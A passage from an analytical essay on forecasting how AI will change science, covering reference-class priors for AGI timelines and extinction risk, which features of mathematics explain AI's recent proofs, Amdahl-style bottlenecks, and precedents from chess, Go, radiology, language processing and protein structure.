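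A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* said that the same prior should work for other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or very accurate ten-year forecasting. This is a good test of the method, because anyone who finds the result absurd for mind reading needs to explain why it is sensible for AGI. Davidson intends his second class to keep the total number of expected revolutions reasonable, but he has little confidence in its exact numbers. Hanson, who reviewed the work before publication, began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions at the start, while in others the reader has to search for them.

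The most serious limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that his isolated observer learns nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 should fall to 4.6 percent. That figure would be the same however much AI had progressed short of AGI. Anyone who has seen the proofs of 2026 has evidence that the method excludes, and should treat 4.6 percent as a starting point to adjust, probably by a lot.

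The mathematical conjectures show how a reference class can go out of date. The research group AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. Davidson thought this was his best data, though the least relevant to AGI. A forecaster who applied that rate to the 4,000 or so problems behind OpenAI's October release would have expected about 24 solutions in a year, far fewer than the 372 families of results, though the two sets of problems aren't strictly comparable. The old statistics were sound, but they came from a time when only people proved theorems. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of change. That doesn't show he was right about how fast an AI would improve itself, and nobody could have learned from his method in 2021 that the change was five years away.

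### Freitas-Groff's classes for AI risk

Freitas-Groff applies reference classes to a question that Narayanan and Kapoor think has none. He asks how likely a superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction by 2070, and how much of humanity's resources it might come to control. His classes include new species much more intelligent than existing ones, other proposed causes of human extinction, earlier inventions, governments and corporations, current AI systems, and defective products such as recalled cars.

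The answers vary enormously between classes. Asteroids, supernovas and similar threats give a weighted average of about 0.005 percent for extinction over fifty years. The arrival of a more intelligent species gives almost 7 percent, largely because so many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. Depending on how the classes are combined, his estimates of the chance of extinction run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his estimates of the share of resources that AGI would control run from 5 to 60 percent. He calls the work rough and recommends adjusting the results by intuition.

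The class of earlier inventions shows how much judgment goes into such figures. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a prior and on how many past inventions looked threatening. Freitas-Groff's prior adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary harmless invention to the record, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n+1) after n harmless inventions. The next invention's chance of killing everyone is then about 6 percent if we count seven threatening inventions and 0.6 percent if we count eighty. These are close to the ends of his range for this class, and he admits that deciding which inventions looked threatening is subjective.

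The result also depends on the kind of average. For the more intelligent species, the ordinary weighted average is 6.7 percent, but the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, is 0.5 percent. The highest estimates strongly influence the ordinary average, while the lowest strongly influence the geometric mean. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that evidence is missing if the choice of average makes a thirteenfold difference. But the exercise still shows that people who are very worried about extinction are mostly thinking of what humans did to other animals, while people who aren't are thinking of something more like asteroids.

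### Choosing the weights

Davidson and Freitas-Groff both deal with rival classes by giving each a weight. For physics, suppose that AI will transform 70 percent of the fields whose work is mostly calculation, 20 percent of the sciences in general, and 5 percent of the fields that depend on slow experiments, all within ten years. Nobody knows these rates, so the numbers are only illustrative. Physics has a claim to belong to all three classes. A forecaster who is impressed by how much physicists calculate might weight them 50, 30 and 20 percent, which gives

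0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 42%

Another, who keeps thinking about how long it takes to build a detector, might weight them 20, 30 and 50 percent:

0.2 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

The two forecasters agree about every base rate, yet one forecast is nearly twice the other. (With the first forecaster's weights, the geometric mean would be 28 percent.) A weighted average therefore shifts their disagreement from classes to weights. This helps somewhat, because they can now see where they differ. But Kokotajlo warns against mixing methods with weights picked by intuition, which he says is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments.

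The simplest justification is to treat each weight as the probability that its class is the right guide. The first forecaster's 50 percent would then mean an even chance that physics will respond to AI as the calculating fields do. The average is valid under this reading as long as the weights cover all the possibilities and only one class can be right. Treating the weights as probabilities also makes them easier to argue about, since evidence that most delays in physics come from experiments should lower that 50 percent. But the average can mislead if the features of several classes act together. It can never exceed the highest base rate, and the right figure sometimes does, as it did for the patient with two symptoms.

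A large sample is a weaker reason to give a reference class a large weight. Of Davidson's four classes, mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he gave them the least influence because he doubted that AGI was much like a theorem. Good data reduces uncertainty about a class's base rate, but it can't show that the new case belongs in the class.

Forecasters can also choose starting weights by intuition and then calculate how results should change them. Davidson does this with different values of his first-trial probability. Suppose we give equal weight to 1/10 and 1/100 in 1956. With one virtual success, the first value implies a 12 percent chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and the second implies a 61 percent chance. Since no one had built AGI by then, the weights should shift from 50 and 50 percent to about 17 and 83 percent.

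The same can happen with physics. After ten years, the first forecaster should raise her weight on the calculating fields from 50 to 83 percent if AI has transformed physics, or cut it to 26 percent if it hasn't, because failure was least likely under that class. Either result comes too late to help with physics, but she could use the new weights for chemistry if she thinks the same causes are at work there.

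Until then, the best support for giving mathematics a large weight would be evidence about what made AI succeed there and whether physics shares those features.

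## Which features of mathematics other sciences share

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on the other planets because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun, take their light from it and are subject to the same gravity, and some have moons. These similarities are real, but having a moon is not what keeps people on Earth alive, and Reid did not know whether the other planets had liquid water or breathable air.

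In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, which are similarities between two cases, from vertical relations, which connect the features within one case. Earth and Jupiter both have moons, which is a horizontal relation. Life on Earth depends on water, which is a vertical one. Hesse thought that the vertical relations in a good analogy have to be causal. Adding more similarities doesn't strengthen an argument from analogy if they had nothing to do with the outcome.

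Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this idea into two tests. Someone who argues by analogy has to say how the shared features produced the outcome in the first case, and there has to be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the second. A known difference that breaks the connection defeats the argument, but other differences don't matter. Mathematicians and physicists both use blackboards, but that similarity fails the first test because blackboards don't explain AI's success in mathematics. The explanation that AI succeeded because a program can check a proof may well pass the first test, but it fails the second for neuroscience, because no program can check a claim about a brain.

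People who explain AI's success in mathematics usually mention one or more of five features: automatic checking, attempts that are easy to repeat, a literature that holds most of the field's knowledge, clear goals, and no need for experiments. Mathematics has all five, so its success alone can't show which of them mattered. A forecaster can look for mathematical results that AI reached without one of the features, or for other fields that have only some of them.

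### Five candidate causes

Automatic checking could have helped in training, because a company can reward a model for millions of correct answers without paying anyone to mark them. AlphaProof learned from formal statements this way, but the companies have published little about how they trained this year's models. Checking could also have helped during the search for a proof, as Neuroskeptic supposes, or afterwards, to persuade people that the proof was right.

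The evidence that formal verification helped the search for proofs is mixed. In October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Its models had a proof in ordinary language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement, which the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The Navier–Stokes agents also had their proof before GPT-6 Astra formalized it. The models may have tested fragments in Lean along the way, but no complete Lean check guided either search. The evidence that verification helped persuade mathematicians is much clearer. They accepted the Riemann proof within days although nobody had read it, and Cutts estimates that reading all 17 million lines would take one person more than 13 working years.

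Repeated attempts are cheap in mathematics because a failed proof uses only computing time. OpenAI could afford to run about 10,000 agents in September and pose about 4,000 problems in October, whereas a chemist who tried 4,000 syntheses would also have to buy the reagents.

A mathematical paper is supposed to contain everything needed to follow its proof. AI has clearly made use of this. Two of August's most exciting results relied on recent papers, and Alpöge started from an argument published in 1969. Frank points out that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Biology papers leave out much more, so students often learn a difficult technique by standing next to someone who can already do it.

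Each of the famous results also answered a question that people had already written down, often decades earlier. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, thinks this was important to the Yang–Mills result. He says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that models can carry out long, technically difficult arguments when the target is fixed and the criteria are clearly written down.

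Mathematics can't tell us how much the absence of experiments mattered, because there are no mathematical results that needed a laboratory to compare with the others. For that we need other sciences. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them:

| Field | Automatic checking | Cheap attempts | Knowledge written down | Clear goals | No experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
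| Theoretical computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theoretical physics | For some calculations | Yes | Mostly | For some problems | Only until a theory needs testing |
| AI research | For most of the engineering | For small experiments | Partly, since companies keep secrets | For some problems | No, but they run on computers |
| Biology and neuroscience | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | For some problems | No |

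Theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do in principle, is the easiest case to predict. OpenAI's ten August results already included work in this field. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him prove a theorem about quantum computing, though he first had to correct some confident wrong answers. Defector's writer is probably right that this field is next. But it is so similar to mathematics that success there is very weak evidence of which of the five features matters. Theoretical physics is more informative because its problems vary so much.

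### Calculations in physics

Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. They had long assumed that one kind of amplitude was zero for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Early in 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists were studying conditions under which it isn't zero. They had worked out the amplitude by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were complicated and they couldn't find a general formula.

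GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions in a special case and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then proved it in a 12-hour run. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*, the team checked that the formula obeyed a standard recursion relation, which builds amplitudes for many particles out of simpler ones. They also checked it against a theorem about what happens when one particle's energy approaches zero.

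The team had a clear question and good ways to catch a wrong answer without Lean or an experiment. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Strominger deliberately chose a problem that had resisted people's efforts but that they understood well enough to state clearly to an AI. The result is therefore good evidence about well-posed calculations but weak evidence about the rest of physics. Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works at OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), on the physics blog 4 gravitons, complained that the paper made it hard to tell how impressed to be, because it explained the division of labour in less detail than the press release and a co-author's posts.

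The same group then asked for a similar result about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Latent Space reports that ChatGPT produced 110 pages of calculations in about a day. The graviton problem was new, but the researchers could use the gluon paper as a template.

In October Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, worked on a harder problem. Physicists often study a theory by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice, and then shrinking the spacing. This works well for the strong force but is difficult for the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simple version of the problem in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending the solution to more complicated cases, including the Standard Model (the accepted theory of the known particles), and GPT-6 Astra led the proof.

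In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Woit, who is usually scathing about AI in physics, finds this paper interesting. As far as he knows, Craig had never written about lattice theory before, so the model supplied much of the missing expertise. It also ran some checks in Lean. Woit could find only three papers by others pursuing Lüscher's approach in the previous 25 years, so the problem may have stayed open partly because few people were working on it.

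Harvard's Matthew Schwartz reached a more cautious conclusion after supervising a research project by Claude. In *Vibe physics*, he calls Claude impressively capable but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge its accuracy. He thinks AI can do frontier physics with the right prompts but does not yet do science from beginning to end.

An earlier paper shows what can happen without a reliable check. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that GPT-5 had supplied the main idea of his article in *Physics Letters B*, which asked whether certain changes to quantum theory are compatible with special relativity. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Jonathan Oppenheim objected that physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and he later added that the paper's argument also pointed in the wrong direction. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Nirmalya Kajuri considers the question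 valid and unsolved, because nobody had yet ruled out a recent model of this kind. The paper had passed peer review, but two physicists who read it closely disagreed about whether its question was open.

### Yang–Mills theory and quantum gravity

The Yang–Mills announcement concerned a theory that physicists had used for decades. According to 4 gravitons in *Yang-Mills Exists*, Yang and Mills wrote down a version in 1954 that would satisfy any physicist but was not enough for mathematicians. One of the Millennium problems asks for a rigorous proof that the quantum theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part.

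Lean accepted OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof, but people then argued about what it had proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points to a sentence in the official description of the problem that excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. A weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations has at least one limit, but not that the limit is unique or behaves as physicists expect. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

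OpenAI also claimed a rigorous "completion" of the Standard Model. Woit replies in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the model in question has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. A proof checker can't settle this objection, because it concerns whether the equations describe our world.

Quantum gravity doesn't even have an agreed statement to prove. Physicists have wanted for about a century to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, posted an attempt he had developed with GPT-6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens.

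Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, builds a quantum theory of gravity from data on null cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in space and time, without choosing a fixed background. As a test, he calculates an amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons and gets a finite answer, whereas the usual method of expanding in powers of the gravitational constant gives infinity. He also recovers the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole and a known correction to it.

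Critics say the attempt fails. Oppenheim wrote that it doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He had also asked Claude to review the paper, and it identified more than ten problems. iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) includes a technical criticism. The laws of general relativity don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and a quantum version should have the same symmetry. The paper takes this symmetry as an axiom, but the critic says the paper never shows that a consistent theory satisfying all the axioms exists.

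These objections are preliminary. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Woit dismissed it without reading it in detail because thousands of similar claims had come to nothing. Kajuri was more favourable, noting that it contains as much material as once took years to produce. Woit's reason for not reading it is still useful to a forecaster. He says that readers know an AI-written mathematics paper contains something worthwhile if it comes with a Lean proof of something important, but that they have no such assurance with a paper on quantum gravity.

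More computing power might not help much either. OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 300 times as many as Chandrasekaran's project used, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Repeating his project 300 times could produce 300 theories of gravity, but no program could pick out the right one. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town similarly warns in Head Topics that, without more data, AI could find many theories that fit everything we know, and we would have no way to choose between them.

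Experiments are supposed to decide between competing physical theories. Science 2.0 gives the example of general relativity, which predicted how far starlight should bend near the Sun. Astronomers tested this at an eclipse in 1919, four years after Einstein completed the theory. But no existing accelerator comes close to the energies at which quantum gravity should have clear effects. Kevin Goldstein, a colleague of Jejjala's, expects the best theoretical physicists to be "silicon-based" within five years but still thinks a unified theory is very unlikely in the near future.

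### AI research and biology

Quantum gravity research involves neither experiments nor laboratory work, whereas AI research depends on experiments but runs most of them on computers, so an AI agent can do them without a laboratory. If the need for experiments were the main obstacle to AI doing science, AI research should be one of the easier empirical sciences for it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question of each paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer it. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

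The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both results, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have appeared since July. Authors may also undervalue an answer that differs from their own. But the difficulty of running experiments doesn't easily explain the result, because the agents managed that part. They had more trouble deciding what would count as an answer and which experiments would help find it. Quantum gravity has a similar difficulty, whereas the gluon problem and the Riemann hypothesis don't. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that a clear goal matters more than whether a field uses experiments.

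Biologists rarely need proofs, but a model can still help them by reading papers, analysing data and suggesting hypotheses. It is hard to establish what the model contributed, as the dispute over an enzyme system in September shows. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover the system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

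The enzyme system may be important whoever found it, but a forecaster wants to know whether a model can make such a discovery from published work. If the model needed the Copenhagen group's findings, the case shows that AI can help people who already have good unpublished data. That would be valuable to biologists, but they would still have to produce the data.

### Three predictions about what comes next

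Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should extend to anything one can "definitely test", including improving AI. In a passage that Understanding AI quoted, he compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent. That level is too low for a weapon, but the same process could enrich the uranium further.

His claim fits software and chip design well, since engineers can test many designs by computer. But "definitely test" also covers cancer drugs, which a large trial can evaluate fairly definitively over several years. If the companies' methods depend on thousands of quick attempts, they won't transfer to drugs just because a test exists. They might transfer if a model could learn good judgment from quick tests and apply it where tests are slow. The October results offer some support for this, since a trained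 model apparently solved many of the problems with little trial and error, but all of those problems were in mathematics.

It would be better to rank individual problems by how clearly people can state them and how quickly they can reject a wrong answer than by whether their field is deductive or inductive. Defector's prediction that AI will move from the deductive sciences to the inductive ones explains why mathematics came before neuroscience. It doesn't explain why AI predicted protein structures, which are studied using laboratory data, years before it solved famous open problems in mathematics. It also doesn't explain the differences within theoretical physics, where Craig's problem and quantum gravity both require long deductions but only one had a well-defined target.

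Understanding AI raises the third possibility, that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The strongest form of this claim is already hard to defend, because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Raju's unpublished physics problems. A weaker form, that skill at solving stated problems doesn't bring skill at choosing them, fits the evidence from AI research. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports Chandrasekaran's similar view that the scientist should choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge whether the answers matter.

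Yudkowsky could reply that people have underestimated each new model, and that AI may also learn to choose good problems. That is possible. Scientists' later use of an idea is a kind of test of its quality, though the result may take decades. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies can find a faster substitute for that test, and we can't learn this from the record in mathematics.

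### Bottlenecks

Even if AI becomes extremely good at part of a science, the rest of the work may limit how fast the science moves. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and his formula applies to research as well. Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the remaining share, 1 − f, as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the overall speed-up is

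1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Imagine a theoretical physicist whose project takes 100 weeks, 90 of them spent on calculation. If AI makes the calculation a hundred times faster, it takes 0.9 weeks, and the other work still takes 10. The project now takes 10.9 weeks, which is about 9 times faster. A biologist whose project also takes 100 weeks spends 30 on reading, analysis and writing and 70 in the laboratory. The same hundredfold speed-up cuts the 30 weeks to 0.3, but the project still takes 70.3 weeks, so it is only about 1.4 times faster. (These shares are illustrative, and there seem to be no good measurements of f for whole sciences.)

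Making the AI faster would hardly help either of them. If it did its part instantly, the physicist's project would be 10 times faster and the biologist's 1.43 times. The gluon paper shows something similar. The internal model took 12 hours to find its proof, and the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. An instant proof would have shortened these stages, including the proof itself, by only about 7 percent.

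But the formula compares two ways of finishing the same project, and AI can also make new projects possible. Strominger said that his team might have found a trick the next day or might never have solved the problem. If they would never have solved it, no finite speed-up describes what AI did. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Once calculation takes little effort, they may do more of it and choose projects that need fewer measurements.

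The most important objection is that AI may also change how scientists choose and run experiments, which would shrink the part of the work that the formula holds fixed. If better choices let the biologist learn as much from half the laboratory work, her project would take 35.3 weeks instead of 70.3, and the overall speed-up would double to 2.8. If robots and simulations made the laboratory part ten times shorter, the overall speed-up would be almost 14, more than the physicist gets from calculating a hundred times faster. A modest improvement in experiments could therefore speed up biology more than any further improvement in reasoning.

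Frank accepts that AI can help to design experiments but says that it can't anticipate what new and clever ones will reveal. But if a laboratory tests twenty hypotheses for each one that works, an AI that could discard half of the bad ones would save years, even if it couldn't predict any result exactly. AI might also slow the laboratory down by proposing so many plausible hypotheses that testing them takes more time.

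Some waiting will remain in any case. Mice take weeks to grow up, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival. AI might help find such a sign, but researchers would first have to check it against patients followed for the full five years.

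## Fields that AI changed earlier: chess, Go, radiology, language processing and protein structure

Nobody has measured how much of a scientist's work AI can speed up. But in a few fields, people have already worked for years alongside a machine that matched their experts, or with a forecast that one would soon arrive. Chess players have done so for almost thirty years and language researchers for about four. These fields are our closest reference class for AI's effect on a community of experts, though the class is very small.

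### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, forty years after the prediction.

Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. In 1998 he tried it against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. They drew 3–3 when both used computers. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it ahead of grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess.

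Many people took this as a model for other work and predicted that a human with a machine would keep beating a machine alone. The lead in chess lasted perhaps fifteen years. The programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, top-level games now nearly always end in a draw.

People kept playing chess after Deep Blue's victory. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 200 million registered members in 2025, though many of those accounts are inactive. The pandemic, a Netflix series and streamers had brought in new players. None of these causes had much to do with Deep Blue, so the boom shows only that a superhuman machine needn't end interest in a game. The prize fund for the world championship match was smaller in 2024 ($2.5 million) than in 1990 ($3 million), even before adjusting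 for inflation.

### Go

Two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or even longer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

By the end of 2017 a successor had beaten that version of AlphaGo 100–0, so human players were useful partners to Go programs for almost no time. A forecast of how long that period would last based on chess would have been badly wrong, even though few fields are as similar as chess and Go.

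AI's effect on how people play Go is unusually well documented. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it uses KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's own best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then began to rise soon after AlphaGo's victory.

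The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in their data. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game, and their quality improved. Before 2016, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09, even though familiar moves had improved too.

Memorising the machine's choices does not seem to explain all of the improvement, because the roughly 60 percent of players' moves that differed from KataGo's also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games no longer matched any earlier game. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and KataGo, which rated the moves, is similar to the programs players train with. But it is far stronger than any person, so its ratings are probably the best available.

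Play improved, but not everyone was happier. Lee said that AlphaGo had made him realise he "must study Go more", but he retired in 2019, calling AI an entity that nobody could defeat. Go also hasn't had a boom like that of chess. In Japan the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

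He was partly right about the capability. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose first results covered 80,000 women, AI support reduced radiologists' image readings by 44 percent without missing more cancers.

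But hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400, 55 percent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Average pay had reached $520,000, up 48 percent in ten years, though inflation accounts for most of that rise.

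Mousa's explanation begins with the fact that radiologists spend only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on things like talking to patients and other doctors. By Amdahl's formula, an AI that read every image instantly would let a radiologist do about 1.6 times as much work. Demand for scans can rise to use that extra capacity, since doctors order more scans when results come back faster, and an ageing population needs more anyway. Models also tend to do worse in hospitals whose patients and scanners differ from those in the training data. When a model misses a tumour, somebody has to be legally responsible, which gives hospitals and insurers a strong reason to keep a doctor's signature on the report.

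Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right. But radiologists train for several years after medical school, so if training programmes had taken his advice, hospitals would have had almost no new ones by the early 2020s, when they were already short of radiologists.

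### Language processing

Researchers in natural language processing build programs that translate, summarise and answer questions. They helped invent the large language model, yet ChatGPT surprised most of them in November 2022. For an oral history in 2025, Quanta Magazine interviewed nineteen people who work or once worked in the field. One recalled that in 2017 his team had dismissed the transformer, the design behind today's models, as a passing fad. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out in 2020 to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick, but after several attempts he had to admit to them that he was wrong.

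Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried the same model on his students' old dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken one student five years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week later, people asked whether it would be the last such conference. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student, knew nobody who quit, but he saw people delay their work or turn cynical.

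The field still grew. Researchers who had rarely met a journalist testified before Congress or raised money for start-ups, and by the December 2023 conference Dugan felt there were more people than good research ideas. The research questions also changed. Potts used to work on whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, which hardly anyone in the field now treats as a central problem. Tom McCoy of Yale complains that his colleagues have become "LLM-ologists", who study commercial products without knowing what data went into them. But he also says linguists can now test ideas they used to debate as philosophy.

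These are the memories of nineteen people, most of whom have done well, and they don't show how many students left or never applied. But the nineteen agree that whole lines of research ended suddenly.

Language processing research had been disrupted before, on a smaller scale. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed that translation kept improving as his team trained its language model on more text, up to well over a trillion words. Established academics feared for their grant applications and students for their dissertations. Company systems dominated translation into English for several years, until an academic group using modest hardware and more efficient software won the main competition in 2013. Research on translation later produced some of the ideas behind today's language models.

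Saphra and colleagues conclude that such crises pass and that researchers should carry on. Their history is encouraging, but it took eight years, longer than most doctorates. A field also recovers more easily when it still has obvious work to do. Google's new system translated only between Arabic and English when it launched, which left researchers with thousands of other languages, whereas ChatGPT took over many tasks at once.

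### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994, a contest held every two years has tested methods for predicting shapes from the chain alone. A score of about 90 out of 100 is considered equal to an experiment. Until 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. The biologist Andrei Lupas, one of the contest's assessors, said AlphaFold2 would change everything.

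DeepMind published 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found no decline in the number of structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, from 2017 to early 2024, and leading journals went on publishing the experiments at about the same rate. It would have been reasonable to forecast instead that laboratories would stop solving structures themselves.

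Experimenters found a use for AlphaFold's predictions in X-ray crystallography, where it is easier to turn measurements into a structure when starting from a similar one. Researchers used to have no such starting point for proteins with no known close relative. By early 2024, more than half of the X-ray crystal structures they solved for such proteins began from an AlphaFold prediction.

Experiments also still provide information that AlphaFold2 doesn't. AlphaFold2 typically gives a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may want its shape when a drug is bound to it. Even among the amino acids that AlphaFold2 places with the most confidence, about 10 percent are meaningfully out of position. Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that tenured specialists prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

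The predictions helped other biologists more visibly. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with no experimental structure before 2021 rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on proteins that had one. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of their work, gives more than 35 percent by 2024. One laboratory used a predicted structure to work out how a zebrafish egg recognises sperm. Hill told Kellogg Insight that such a team would once have had to wait and hope for someone else to make the breakthrough. Early drug testing on the newly predicted proteins had not risen by 2024, probably because biologists must first find out which of them matter in disease.

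It is less clear whether AlphaFold2 has made structural biology more adventurous, as three other studies show:

- Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly. Deposits rose by 41 percent for a fully covered protein, but the increase came from further work on proteins that people had already solved. First structures did not increase, and entirely new kinds of fold became rarer.
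- Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.
- Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who build on AlphaFold2 deposit 45 to 49 percent more structures than other structural biologists, and more unusual ones.

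The 41 percent figure compares proteins with one another, so it could arise without any growth in the total if laboratories switched from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. That switch should have raised the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for the deposited proteins, but Hill and Stein found that this average barely changed. The third study compares users with other researchers, and it acknowledges that the users may have been more innovative or better funded to begin with. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the study as an independent analysis, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, acknowledges DeepMind's support.

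All four studies are mainly about people who use structures or determine them by experiment. AlphaFold2 solved the problem facing a different group, the researchers who had been trying to predict structures. Their position was much closer to that of the language researchers, and observers at the 2020 contest described shock and denial. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told Fortune (2025) that learning to use it is now "just a part of training to be a molecular biologist". He left DeepMind for Anthropic in 2026, and the original team has since broken up, according to Scientific American, but the database is still online.

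### Many sciences at once

Studies of one field can't show whether its experience is typical. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked at 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI and identified about 311,000, or 0.75 percent.

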